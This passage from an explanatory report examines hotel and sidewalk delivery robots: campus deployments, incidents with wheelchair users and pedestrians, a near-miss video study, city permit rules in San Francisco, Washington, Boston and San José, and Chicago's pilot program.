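According to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*, a city government page, the chain now has 20 hotels in Japan and one each in Seoul and New York. Kodama had said the chain planned to have 26 in Japan by 2022. At one Tokyo branch, holograms of dinosaurs, samurai and ninjas greet guests at an unstaffed reception. A hologram attracts attention as a robot does, but has no battery to recharge or joints to repair. Physical robots remain elsewhere, including at the Haneda branch, where SoraNews24 (2025) found two dinosaurs and a humanoid at the desk.

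People still do most of the physical work. The Telegraph's *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (2026) describes human "stagehands" at a Tokyo branch who deal with mishaps, tidy the bedrooms and water the plants. Managers have claimed that robots could eventually save 75% of labor costs. The chain now relies less on robots for publicity. According to an AI News summary (2026), in April 2026 it extended a different Guinness record, for the most rooms themed around a partner's brand, with a room devoted to spicy cod roe.

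### Delivery robots in other hotels

Most hotel robots today do much less than Henn na's did. An employee loads an item, the robot drives it along mapped, level corridors to the guest's door, and the guest takes it out. Restaurant robots make a similar but shorter trip from the kitchen to the table. National Geographic's *My robot concierge* reports that Yotel, Marriott, Hilton and Wyndham all use delivery robots for routine work. If one of these robots breaks down, an employee can deliver the item instead, and the guest can still reach reception.

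The Maldron Hotel in Newcastle, England, doubled its room service revenue with a delivery robot, according to *Dalata's Newcastle Maldron hotel DOUBLES room service revenue with robot assistant* (Corry, 2026). Staff could stay in the bar and restaurant instead of leaving to make deliveries. Some of the extra revenue may come from novelty or digital ordering, and revenue doesn't show how often the robot needed help. Even so, the hotel has avoided Henn na's main mistake, because the robot carries the orders while staff still handle conversation with guests.

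Guests still complain about hotel robots. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *From negative feedback to actionable insights*, collected 20,900 low-rated reviews that mentioned robots in Chinese hotels between 2021 and 2024. They used software to group the reviews into ten themes, based on words that tend to occur together. Inflexibility was the most common theme, with 2,852 reviews. One guest complained that a robot had told them to find a human during checkout, much as Henn na's robot receptionists left passports to the staff. Slowness was third, with 2,530 reviews, and about three quarters of these were about delays to a service the guest was waiting for. Jiang and Luo mention crowded corridors and elevators as causes. Another 2,254 reviews described malfunctions, including robots that got stuck or stopped midway.

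The ranking is rough because the software's sorting agreed only moderately with that of human readers. The reviews come only from dissatisfied guests and cover talking and cleaning robots as well as delivery robots. They show how hotel robots fail, but they can't be used to work out what share of deliveries go wrong, and they don't cover restaurants.

A new hotel in Shenzhen, China, will test Sawada's original idea again. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese robot maker, and a state tourism company plan to have robots do every job there. The hotel will have 44 rooms (Panduro, 2026, *Kina åbner hotel kun med robotter som personale*). A trial run should begin at the end of 2026, followed by the full opening in 2027 (Makarova, 2026, *В этом отеле вам не придётся общаться с людьми*).

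*A Shenzhen hotel plans to use a fully robotic staff* (Toohey, 2026) describes a plan to give each task its own type of robot. In a demonstration, the luggage robot, which can carry 300 kg, rode the elevator by itself. Being able to ride elevators would remove one of the limits that stopped Henn na's robot porters, and a new building can have level floors and covered routes throughout. Even in a building designed around robots, the hotel would still have to decide who copies a passport when the scanner rejects it and whom a guest can call at 3 a.m.

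## University campuses as the first territory of delivery robots

Robots that deliver food outdoors have to use paths built for pedestrians. Companies started on university campuses, where conditions are easier than on city streets. Kiwibot, a Colombian startup whose robots had remote human supervisors, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and made about 150,000 deliveries there, according to *Kiwibot* (Bizkova, 2021). Starship Technologies, from Estonia, brought its robots to George Mason University in Virginia in early 2019 and sent 30 more to Northern Arizona University that March. Starship's robots are six-wheeled boxes about 2 feet (60 cm) tall that travel at 4 mph (6.4 km/h).

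Starship's service eventually reached 67 campuses, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). On June 4, 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced it would leave all its US campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot food delivery in cities. Avride, a Texas company that had robots on four campuses, is taking over 21 of Starship's. It planned to be on more than 25 by the end of September, according to Woolsey's *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus* (2026). Robot.com planned to add ten campuses, according to *Robot.com and Grubhub Expand Autonomous Delivery to 10 New Campuses* (2026). If both plans went ahead, robots are working on at least 35 US campuses, about half as many as Starship served at its peak.

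Starship reports more than 10 million deliveries and Avride more than 600,000, but both companies also work in cities, so these totals don't show how many deliveries were on campuses. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–2026 academic year.

### What makes a campus easier

A university controls most of its own land, so a company can settle the routes with one institution. At Notre Dame, the ordering company Grubhub agreed on the routes with the university's operations and safety staff before Starship's robots arrived, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame food delivery robots join mass exodus from college campuses* (2026). Food On Demand reports that Avride can map a campus, check the routes, agree on pickup and delivery points and run tests in as little as two to three weeks.

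Short trips make up for the robots' low speed. A robot moving at 4 mph takes about 11 minutes to travel three quarters of a mile, which is a 15-minute walk at 3 mph. Short distances also let someone walk over to a robot that gets stuck. The University of Southern Indiana (USI, 2023) told students that Kiwibot would have a team on site.

A campus has few fast roads, so a delivery robot seldom has to judge a gap in traffic, where a mistake could cause a crash. The same layout keeps away competitors that deliver by car. Restaurant Business' *Grubhub takes robot delivery college* notes that campuses can be harder for cars to deliver to.

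Dense demand on a campus spreads the cost of mapping over many orders. Ohio State typically has about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 per robot. Avride's chief executive called campuses "almost ideal environments" for this reason, according to EVMagz. But the demand is steady only during term, and Starship estimates that its campus robots had about seven months of work a year. A Starship executive told Axios that 15 deliveries a day all year is much better than 12 or 13 a day for six or seven months. Each robot would make about 5,500 deliveries a year at the first rate and 2,700 at most at the second, which helps explain why Starship left campuses, its easiest territory.

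Students are also easy customers because they are used to ordering by app and most can step around a knee-high robot. The Robot Report's *Big robot on campus* (2026) describes a survey of 5,000 students on 65 campuses in which 95% liked or loved Starship's robots. Approval can be that high even if the robots cause serious problems for a few people.

### The robot on the curb ramp

In October 2019, Starship began testing about 25 delivery robots around the University of Pittsburgh campus. On October 21, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student there who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, while a robot sat motionless on the curb ramp at the far side. It stayed there as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. In an essay for CityLab (2019), she describes climbing the curb beside the ramp, a painful move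 that could have left her stuck halfway up.

Ackerman posted about the incident on Twitter, and the university paused the tests less than two hours later (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). Starship apologized, saying that its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp, and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. Martines reports in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots returned that Friday under human supervision, after Starship changed their routes to leave more space at crosswalks. Kingson writes in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) that the service became operational in January.

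The robot had stopped out of the traffic, ready to cross, and while stationary it couldn't run into anyone. But it was blocking the ramp Ackerman needed to get out of the road, so the robot's safe state put her in danger. A bumper, a laser scanner or a lower speed would not have helped, because the robot never touched her. The hospital robot in Sønderborg caused the same kind of problem when it stopped and blocked a corridor, but the result there was a delayed meal.

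A mapping error at one intersection probably doesn't explain all the problems. Earlier the same day, another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, could not get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk. A third, Alisa Grishman, said she was stuck behind one on a curb ramp for three traffic light cycles (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*).

If the robot waits farther back from the ramp, it could block people traveling along the sidewalk instead. Ackerman doubted that any suitable place existed. A wide sidewalk probably has one, but on a narrow sidewalk the robot may need a different route. It could also move aside when someone approaches, if it detects them early enough and has room. Girma (2020), walking with a guide dog, waited for a robot to roll away, but it stayed where it was.

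Consultation had not prevented the problem in Pittsburgh. Before issuing a permit, the city made Starship meet local groups because officials were worried about wheelchair users and blind people. Starship also said it had tested its robots with disability organizations. People at a meeting can agree that robots must keep ramps clear, but they won't find a mistake in the map of one intersection. Having a wheelchair user try each crossing while a robot waited there might have exposed the mistake.

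A robot can also hurt someone while moving out of the way. In September 2023, a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked down a parking attendant, according to a police report obtained by 404 Media and described in *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize*. It began to drive away, then reversed toward her while she was still on the ground. Starship told 404 Media that the robot had touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. According to the police report, however, no vehicle was trying to enter the garage the second time, when the robot reversed. The attendant sued Starship in July 2026, alleging negligence and product liability, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026).

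### Near misses at Northern Arizona University

For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues measured how often delivery robots got in people's way at Northern Arizona University. They put cameras at ten busy places on campus for five clear days in fall 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

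The researchers looked for places where the paths of a robot and a person crossed within about five seconds. They then calculated the post-encroachment time (PET):

PET = t₂ − t₁

Here t₁ is when the first of the two leaves the shared spot, and t₂ is when the second arrives. A short PET means a near miss. Two researchers reviewed every clip that contained a robot and settled any large disagreement together. They left out cases where someone approached a robot on purpose.

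That left 201 encounters, nine of them with people who were neither walking nor cycling, such as scooter riders. The other 192 were:

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (PET up to 1.5 s) | 38 | 2 |
| Moderate (over 1.5 s, up to 3 s) | 54 | 12 |
| Normal (over 3 s, up to 5 s) | 77 | 9 |

More than half of these encounters were therefore moderate or dangerous. In 12 of them the PET was zero, which means either a collision or a person's body directly above the robot. Gehrke and colleagues don't distinguish between the two cases.

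These shares apply only to close encounters. The researchers' traffic counts allow a rough estimate of how common those were. The ten sites averaged about four robots per 15 minutes, so if each site supplied a similar amount of video, the cameras recorded about 3,000 robot passages, with one close encounter for every 15 passages and one dangerous one for every 75. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers counted only robots that crossed one edge of each site.

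"Dangerous" may also be too strong. The researchers took their thresholds from studies of road traffic and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 m, while a robot at 4 mph travels 2.7 m. Someone who passes 2.7 m in front of a robot at that speed may be in no danger. The measure is better for comparing situations than for predicting injuries.

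When the robot reached the shared spot first, 29% of its encounters with pedestrians were dangerous, compared with 14% when the pedestrian got there first. In half of the dangerous encounters where the robot was first, the pedestrian did nothing to avoid it, perhaps because they hadn't noticed a machine less than 2 feet high.

Crowding alone didn't cause the conflicts. The second-busiest site for pedestrians had no close encounters, and its path was 19 feet (6 m) wide with no junctions. A site with three junctions and less than a third as many pedestrians had 55, though it also had more than twice as many robots. Gehrke and colleagues recommend routes that run alongside the main flow of pedestrians and cross it as rarely as possible. They also suggest moving delivery points away from bicycle racks. A university can make both changes on its own land.

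### What a campus record is worth in a city

Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, calls campuses "closed, controlled environments" that gave the company the experience to work in open cities. This is partly right, because millions of deliveries are a good test of wheels, batteries and navigation. But those deliveries provide evidence only about situations the robots encountered.

Suppose one campus delivery in ten crosses a busy street, while each city delivery crosses four. A million campus deliveries would then include 100,000 busy crossings, the same number as 25,000 city deliveries. A company could have an excellent campus record and still know little about how its robots handle busy crossings, the most dangerous part of city delivery. The Pittsburgh test is consistent with this, since trouble arose within weeks on a campus with a four-lane street through it.

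Starship's existing deliveries in cities are better evidence. The company says its robots make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, but the announcement gives no figures for injuries or blocked sidewalks.

One company's campus record doesn't automatically apply to another's robots either. Bowling Green State University in Ohio switched from Starship to Avride in 2026, and its dining service expects the new robots to be safer because they share technology with Avride's robotaxis. Avride's delivery robots are also much larger than Starship's, which should make them easier to see but leaves less room for a wheelchair on a curb ramp.

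A city's sidewalks also have more small children and older people with walkers than a campus does, and many of them will never order from a robot. In a survey that Gehrke and colleagues ran alongside their video study, frequent users of the delivery service tended to be more comfortable with dodging a robot, so people who never use it may be less tolerant. City sidewalks may also have rental scooters. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 24 interviews with disabled residents, officials, companies and others, found that both scooters and robots create obstacles for disabled people. A robot might leave enough room for a wheelchair on an empty sidewalk but not beside a parked scooter.

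Campuses get bad weather too. Ohio State set its record of 2,054 deliveries in a day on January 23, 2026, just before a winter storm. But a university can send its own staff to clear the robots' routes. In many cities, each property owner must clear the sidewalk outside their building, so one uncleared stretch can block a route or leave a narrow track for robots and pedestrians to share. The Arizona video was filmed only in clear weather and in the daytime, so it can't show how people and robots would manage on such a track.

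Vandalism may be harder to control in a city, where a company can't rely on a university to discipline the culprits. In Sheffield, England, people damaged Starship's robots during a 2026 pilot. Gagadget reports that Starship stopped the service because of vandalism and residents' fears about privacy and jobs, but according to iXBT.com, Starship says the trial ended as planned.

A city also has no single landowner responsible for the whole route. When Ackerman complained, the university was able to have the tests paused within two hours, but someone stuck behind a robot on a city street may not know whether to call the robot company, the restaurant or the city.

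## How city permits limit sidewalk delivery robots

A city controls its sidewalks, so it can require delivery companies to get a permit to use them. The permit can at least establish whom to call about a stuck robot. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) requires each robot to carry a unique identifier and contact details for someone available around the clock. In Washington, DC, the District Department of Transportation asks people to report dangerous robots to the company whose details appear on them (*Personal Delivery Devices*). Cities also use permits to limit where, when and how fast the robots may travel, much as an operational design domain does.

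### The conditions in four cities

San Francisco has some of the strictest rules. The Associated Press reported that Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted to ban the robots in 2017 but settled for permits and a citywide limit of nine robots. The board's *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows companies to use the robots only for tests. The permit form is dated January 2025, so the city was still applying these rules then.

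Washington issues permits for ordinary deliveries. Boston's standards are not law. City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* lists them for companies that want to run an experiment there, and the city was still looking for applicants in August 2026. San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* describes San José's draft rules from July 2026. City officials planned to take a final proposal to the council in September.

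| | San Francisco | Washington, DC | Boston | San José |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Rules for tests | Rules for commercial permits | Standards for applicants | Draft |
| Top speed | 3 mph | 10 mph | About 5 mph | 5 mph on sidewalks, paths and crosswalks |
| Weight | None stated | 90 lb without cargo, with temporary increases | 150 lb with cargo | None stated |
| Place | Certain zones and sidewalks | Sidewalks, crosswalks and alleys | A couple of neighborhoods | Sidewalks; bikeways in a pilot |
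| Hours | Applicant proposes them | None stated | 5 a.m. to midnight | None stated |
| Weather | None stated | None stated | No severe weather | None stated |
| Fleet size | 3 per permit, 9 citywide | None stated | 12 at first | No fixed limit |
| Human nearby | Within 30 feet (9 m) | None stated | None stated | None stated |

San Francisco's rules on where the robots may operate are the most detailed. The sidewalk must be in an area zoned for production, design and repair, and not on a street the city has identified as a high-injury corridor. It must also have an effective width of six feet (1.8 m), or enough room for the robots, their operators and a path for pedestrians, including people with disabilities.

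Most of these conditions fit ISO's headings for an ODD. Zoning and sidewalk width count as scenery, and Boston's rule against operating during snow emergencies is an environmental condition. Boston also keeps robots away from parades and road races and asks for extra caution near schools and senior housing. These conditions concern the people around the robot.

Some conditions are easier to check than others. An inspector with a speed gun can check Washington's limit of 10 mph. Boston's robots "shouldn't go much faster than 5 miles an hour", which leaves it unclear whether 6 mph is allowed. They may also run in "moderate inclement weather", a condition even more open to interpretation.

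Engineers write an ODD for one system and know what its sensors can detect, whereas a city usually writes one set of permit conditions for every company that applies, based mainly on what it knows about its sidewalks. San Francisco could tailor its conditions to each company's robots, because applicants must submit technical specifications and the public works director can add conditions to an individual permit.

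### Washington's changing weight limit

In Washington, DDOT now gives a limit of 90 lb for delivery robots. The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Act of 2018* replaced the city's pilot with a permit program. The D.C. Council's *Personal delivery device operation*, which is easy to mistake for the current rules, limits robots to less than 50 lb without cargo and excludes them from the Central Business District. These limits appear to date from the pilot.

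D.C.'s 90 lb limit then became too low for some robots that companies wanted to use. According to the D.C. Council's *PDD Weight Limit Emergency Declaration Resolution of 2026* (2026), the council passed emergency and temporary laws in 2025 to allow heavier robots. Sharon Kershbaum, in *Testimony of DDOT Director*, told the council that the temporary limit was 250 lb and would expire on May 14, 2026. A permanent bill would set the limit at 275 lb.

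The council then passed another emergency increase, which ran from May 30 to August 28, 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Unless the council has extended it or passed the permanent bill, the limit is back to 90 lb, and a 200 lb robot that was legal under the increase is now illegal.

DDOT issued permits to Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics on July 16, while the weight-limit increase was in force. DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026) describes their territory as "the core of the District". The pilot rules had kept robots out of the business district, so the city has reversed its position on both where robots may operate and how much they may weigh. The only earlier permit holder, Kiwibot (now Robot.com), had worked in and around two universities with robots that weighed well under 90 lb.

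### Where the numbers came from

Some of the numerical limits came from bargaining. The marked-up text of San Francisco's ordinance shows that an earlier version allowed 2 mph and two robots per company, before the supervisors raised the limits to 3 mph and three robots. They also changed the rule on the distance between robot and operator.

Washington based its permit terms on the results of its pilot, but the pilot rules had already set the top speed at 10 mph. The city raised the weight limit from 50 to 90 lb and then temporarily to 250 lb to accommodate heavier robots that companies were selling, so the limit is weak evidence of what weight is safe.

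Los Angeles seems to have borrowed from its rental scooter rules for its delivery robot permit. Several pages of the city transportation department's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* carry the heading "Dockless Mobility Annual Permit". The form dates from Eric Garcetti's time as mayor, so the terms may have changed since. It limits each company to 75 robots per neighborhood in up to three neighborhoods. The company can add three more neighborhoods if those score low enough on the city's equity index, for a maximum of 450 robots. A cap per neighborhood makes sense for both scooters and robots because both crowd sidewalks, but robots also have to detect pedestrians.

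Boston consulted its disability commission, a pedestrian group and others. It also held workshops at three branch libraries, where dozens of children moved around the robots and suggested how they should communicate with people. The workshops probably helped the city more in deciding how robots should signal and behave around people than in setting the weight limit.

San Francisco's form, DDOT's list and Boston's standards set speeds without a stopping distance, whereas an engineer sets a warehouse robot's speed according to how far ahead its scanner can detect a person. If a delivery robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 2 m/s every second, it needs about 0.9 m to stop from 3 mph, 1.9 m from Boston's limit of 5 mph and 6.3 m from Washington's limit of 10 mph. Washington's limit thus allows a stopping distance more than three times as long as Boston's. Many robots are slower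 than Washington's limit, so it may matter only when a company introduces a faster one.

### Maps, reports and removal

A company can turn a permitted area into a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that the software is meant to keep the robot from crossing. Los Angeles asks for the deployment area as a shapefile, a standard map format that software can read directly. San Francisco asks for scaled maps of each route showing the width of every sidewalk and crosswalk. Like a vacuum's no-go zone, a geofence fails if the robot calculates its position incorrectly.

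Cities also require companies to share data. San Francisco requires all test data every month, including the robots' positions, along with any collisions, malfunctions, tampering and complaints. Los Angeles requires companies to follow the Mobility Data Specification, a common format for sharing vehicle data with cities. Washington requires a report of any incident that injures a person or animal or damages property.

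A city could use position data to check automatically whether a robot left its zone or broke the speed limit. The same data are much less useful for finding blocked sidewalks. A robot that waits on a curb ramp while a wheelchair user is stuck in the road produces the same position data as one that waits there for the crossing to clear. If the person eventually gets past, there is no injury or damage, so Washington's reporting rule wouldn't cover the incident. The city would learn about it only if someone complained.

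San José's draft provides for fines and the loss of a permit. In San Francisco, if a company breaks its permit conditions in a way that creates a significant risk to public safety, the public works director must revoke the permit immediately, and the company can't get another. This penalty gives companies a strong incentive to comply, but also a reason to play down incidents in their own monthly reports.

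Removing a stuck robot is more urgent than revoking a company's permit. San José's draft would give companies "a reasonable amount of time" to remove a stuck robot, and Washington's pilot rules allowed 24 hours. But in Pittsburgh, a robot on a curb ramp endangered a wheelchair user before the traffic light had finished changing. Los Angeles gives a company 10 business days to remove its fleet after the city ends its permit. Boston wants companies to be able to lock down and remove their robots whenever a safety concern arises.

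### When a state sets the rules

US cities get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can replace local rules and forbid cities from imposing stricter ones. If a state set statewide speed and weight limits and barred cities from adding other conditions, a city could no longer require six feet of sidewalk or exclude robots from its most dangerous streets.

No uniform policies currently govern delivery robots' use of sidewalks, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Companies have good reason to want them, because a robot that complies in Los Angeles may be too fast for San Francisco, and each city requires different paperwork. But sidewalks differ more than roads do, and a state can't easily write one rule that suits both a wide suburban path and a narrow downtown sidewalk full of café tables. A state could instead set minimum standards for braking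 and incident reports and let cities choose which streets the robots may use.

### Bus-shelter glass in Chicago

Chicago's pilot program shows that a lot can go wrong even when a robot stays within limits like these. The city council approved the program in 2022, and Coco and Serve had about 100 robots there by spring 2026. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, describes two crashes in March 2026.

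On March 22, at about 4 p.m., a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in the West Town neighborhood. Two days later, at about 8:30 a.m., a Coco robot hit a shelter in Lincoln Park. The crashes injured nobody, but people often stand or sit behind that glass.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot had several layers of detection, so that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure. This time three failed at once, which Kashani called unusual, but layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle only once in a million times. But if all three have trouble detecting clean glass under a gray sky, they can miss it together nearly as often as one would alone.

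Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, suspects that the light and reflections contributed. Dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, but rain can then wash it clean. One of Kumar's doctoral students is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, since sound doesn't pass through it as light does.

In the second crash, according to Coco, muted light made the glass hard for the robot to detect, and a remote operator chose to steer around a post by going through the shelter. The company said it had since told its operators never to go through a shelter, even if the way looks clear.

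None of the limits in the table would clearly have prevented either crash. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that both companies' robots are limited to 5 mph, but a robot can break glass at that speed. The crashes happened in daylight and in weather that Boston would allow. San Francisco's rule that an operator must stay nearby would have had the best chance of preventing them, because a person next to the robot could have seen the shelter and stopped the robot. That rule would also remove most of the savings from using a robot.

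The permits lacked a simple condition that robots must keep out of bus shelters. Both companies addressed this themselves after the crashes. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters, which requires a correct map of the shelters but not a sensor that can detect glass. Coco relied on training and clearer guidance for its operators. A city could add such a condition to its permits, but it would first have to know that glass was a problem for these robots, and their makers were in a better position to know that than any transportation department.

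### A crowd of robots

On August 31, 2026, a woman running in Chicago's Lincoln Park filmed a cluster of Coco robots on the sidewalk. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said an error made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day. The company apologized for the inconvenience.

Robots can crowd a sidewalk even when each one obeys the speed limit and stays inside its area, and the fleet is within its permitted size. Los Angeles would allow 75 robots in one neighborhood but doesn't prevent them from all being on the same block. Boston's first 12 robots could also fill a narrow sidewalk.

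San Francisco's ordinance allows the public works director to limit how many robots may be in the same area at once and to set a minimum distance between them. A spacing rule would work well with a geofence system because the company already tracks every robot. The software would have to hold some robots at the station until others had moved on, which would delay a few orders at the start of the day.

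### What residents object to

By late November 2025, more than 800 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot pilot. Josh Robertson, who wrote the petition, wanted the city to publish its findings on safety and accessibility, hold a public hearing and then set clear rules. CBS News reports that obstruction was the most common theme in the responses he collected, with robots stopping in the middle of sidewalks or crosswalks. People who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected, and some responses described collisions.

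A petition attracts people who already dislike the robots, so it can't show how often these problems occur, but it can identify problems that the permit conditions don't cover. A wheelchair user behind a stopped robot is affected most by the clear width beside it and how long it takes to move. Of the four cities in the table, only San Francisco sets a width.

Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his Chicago apartment, stumbled over a delivery robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, a safety feature. He needed stitches and has a scar. The flag makes a low robot easier to notice from a distance, but it didn't help around a blind corner, and it put a pole near his face as he fell. San José's draft would require flags on smaller robots. A pole that bends easily would keep most of the benefit, but the city would have to specify one.

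At San José's online meeting in July 2026, several residents urged the city to consult more people with disabilities. Another asked what the public would get in exchange for "ceding public paths to private companies". Delivery robots have also drawn privacy objections. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) covers two class actions that accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information. San Francisco requires applicants to provide a written privacy policy, and Boston wants companies to avoid collecting information that identifies residents.

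### How the companies answer

The companies argue mainly that robots replace cars. Kashani said that every robot trip is one less car trip, and a Coco representative told the city council in Culver City, California, that it makes no sense to send a two-ton car less than a mile with a one-pound burrito. This argument is strong when the alternative is a car, but a robot may also replace a courier on a bicycle or a customer who would have walked, and cheaper delivery could lead people to order more often. Chicago set up its pilot partly to find out whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips.

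Coco told Axios that robots make up for a shortage of couriers, especially in bad weather and at dinnertime, and that it creates about one operations job for every 10 robots (*Restaurant delivery robots return to D.C. with AI upgrade*, 2026). Customers can ask for a human courier instead, but this doesn't protect pedestrians, who never agreed to share the sidewalk with robots.

Coco also shares anonymous sidewalk data with BlindSquare, an app that warns visually impaired people about obstacles such as construction. This could help on a street with frequent roadworks, but it doesn't help a wheelchair user behind a stopped robot. The New Jersey center notes that delivery pilots don't appear to store and share this kind of data, apart from a separate project in Hoboken to map sidewalk accessibility, even though companies talk about its benefits.

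### A million miles and one bus shelter

In its response to the March crash, Coco gave a mileage figure, which is rare. The company said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind. The implied rate of one per million miles is imprecise because it is based on a single event. If such crashes happened once every 300,000 miles on average, a fleet would still have about a 15% chance of recording no more than one in a million miles.

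"Of this kind" also limits the claim to crashes into bus shelters, which leaves out people who trip over a robot or wait behind one. Kashani called Serve's safety record "really, really awesome" without giving the miles traveled or the number of injuries.

Chicago may already have most of what it needs to calculate a better rate. Both companies must report injuries as a condition of their permits, and the city reviews their monthly reports, according to WBEZ (2026). The robots' software must also track their positions, so the companies can count the miles traveled. Robertson's request that the city publish safety data is therefore modest, and publication would help the companies if their record is as good as they say. Blocked sidewalks would still need a separate count, and since December 2025 the city's non-emergency service, 311, has had a category for residents' complaints about robots.

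### Dot and the bike lane

DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, doesn't fit rules that cities wrote for robots the size of a picnic cooler. It is about five feet (1.5 m) tall and can travel in bikeways at up to 20 mph. With the same braking as in the earlier example, it would need about 23 m to stop from 20 mph, twelve times the distance a robot needs at 5 mph.

In Washington, Dot would exceed the speed limit, and bike lanes aren't on the list of places where a robot may go. San Francisco's ordinance covers sidewalks but not streets under the transportation agency's jurisdiction, so its 3 mph limit wouldn't apply in a bike lane. Boston's 5 mph standard refers to robots on sidewalks around pedestrians. A sidewalk rule can therefore exclude Dot completely or fail to cover the fastest part of its trip.

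San José's draft sets speed limits by surface. Every robot must keep to 5 mph on sidewalks, pedestrian paths and crosswalks, but Dot could go faster in bikeways under a separate one-year pilot. Dot would therefore have to detect which surface it is on. A bike lane and a sidewalk may be less than a meter apart, so a position error that hardly matters for a slow robot could make Dot follow the wrong speed limit. Dot would also need about 19 m to slow from 20 to 5 mph, so it would have to start braking well before the sidewalk.

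Cyclists in San José have objected. "Bike lanes are for bikes, which seems rather obvious," one said in ABC7 News' *San Jose cyclists may soon have to share bike lanes*. Robots smaller and slower than Dot can also injure cyclists. In October 2025, an Avride robot collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving the cyclist with a concussion and a broken collarbone. That type of robot weighs up to 55 lb and has a top speed of 5 mph. According to the New Jersey center, the robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it.

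DoorDash could argue that a faster robot fits a bike lane better because it can keep pace with the traffic there. A cyclist riding at 12 mph approaches a 5 mph robot at a relative speed of 7 mph and may have to swerve around it, whereas DoorDash's robot, Dot, could match the cyclist's speed. But at 20 mph, Dot would overtake the same cyclist at a relative speed of 8 mph, in a lane that may be too narrow for both. Because the speed difference matters as well as the top speed, a limit on how fast Dot may pass a cyclist would address the danger more directly than a limit on top speed alone. A broken-down Dot would still force cyclists into car traffic.

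San José officials plan to extend the bikeway pilot only if they judge it a success, and have said they will look at its effect on cyclists. According to Raincross Gazette's *City Moves Closer to Allowing Delivery Robots on Riverside Streets*, a council committee in Riverside, also in California, voted unanimously in January 2026 to have staff draft rules for Dot and similar robots.

### Pilots, pauses and ward vetoes

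Most cities that have recently considered delivery robots have chosen a temporary program. Culver City approved a one-year pilot on August 10, 2026, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the council in nearby Glendale voted 3–2 for a moratorium. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* later reported that the council had not adopted an immediate moratorium and would develop a citywide pilot instead. Toronto banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021.

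Pilots let a city reverse its decisions easily, but they shouldn't run indefinitely. In 2022, Smart Cities Dive reported that researchers had concluded sidewalk robots needed more pilots before they were ready for permanent programs. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), which quotes a consultant from an earlier four-city trial, says the robots have since become smaller and slower as the market has consolidated. Washington's higher weight limit and Dot's arrival suggest that this trend isn't universal.

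Chicago gives an emerging business permit to companies whose activity doesn't fit its existing licenses. According to McDevitt (2025) in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, these permits last two years and the city doesn't intend them to be renewable. In May 2025, however, a council committee considered a two-year renewal for the delivery robot company Coco. The city's business department said the renewal would allow more time to test the service.

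Individual council members also influence where the robots go. In March 2026, Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward, refused to let them expand there after a survey in which 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the idea, WBEZ reports. Respondents may not be typical of the ward. Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026) notes that such refusals can limit deployment in specific areas even while the citywide pilot continues. La Spata's refusal limits the operating area because residents haven't agreed to share their sidewalks, and the ward boundary is unrelated to what the robots can detect.

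Serve was still expanding in Chicago in early December 2026, when it added three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot can't continue past May 2027 without a decision by the city council. By then Coco will have been licensed in Chicago for about two and a half years, and council members could ask for the injury reports and mileage from that period before they vote.

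## Remote operators behind service robots

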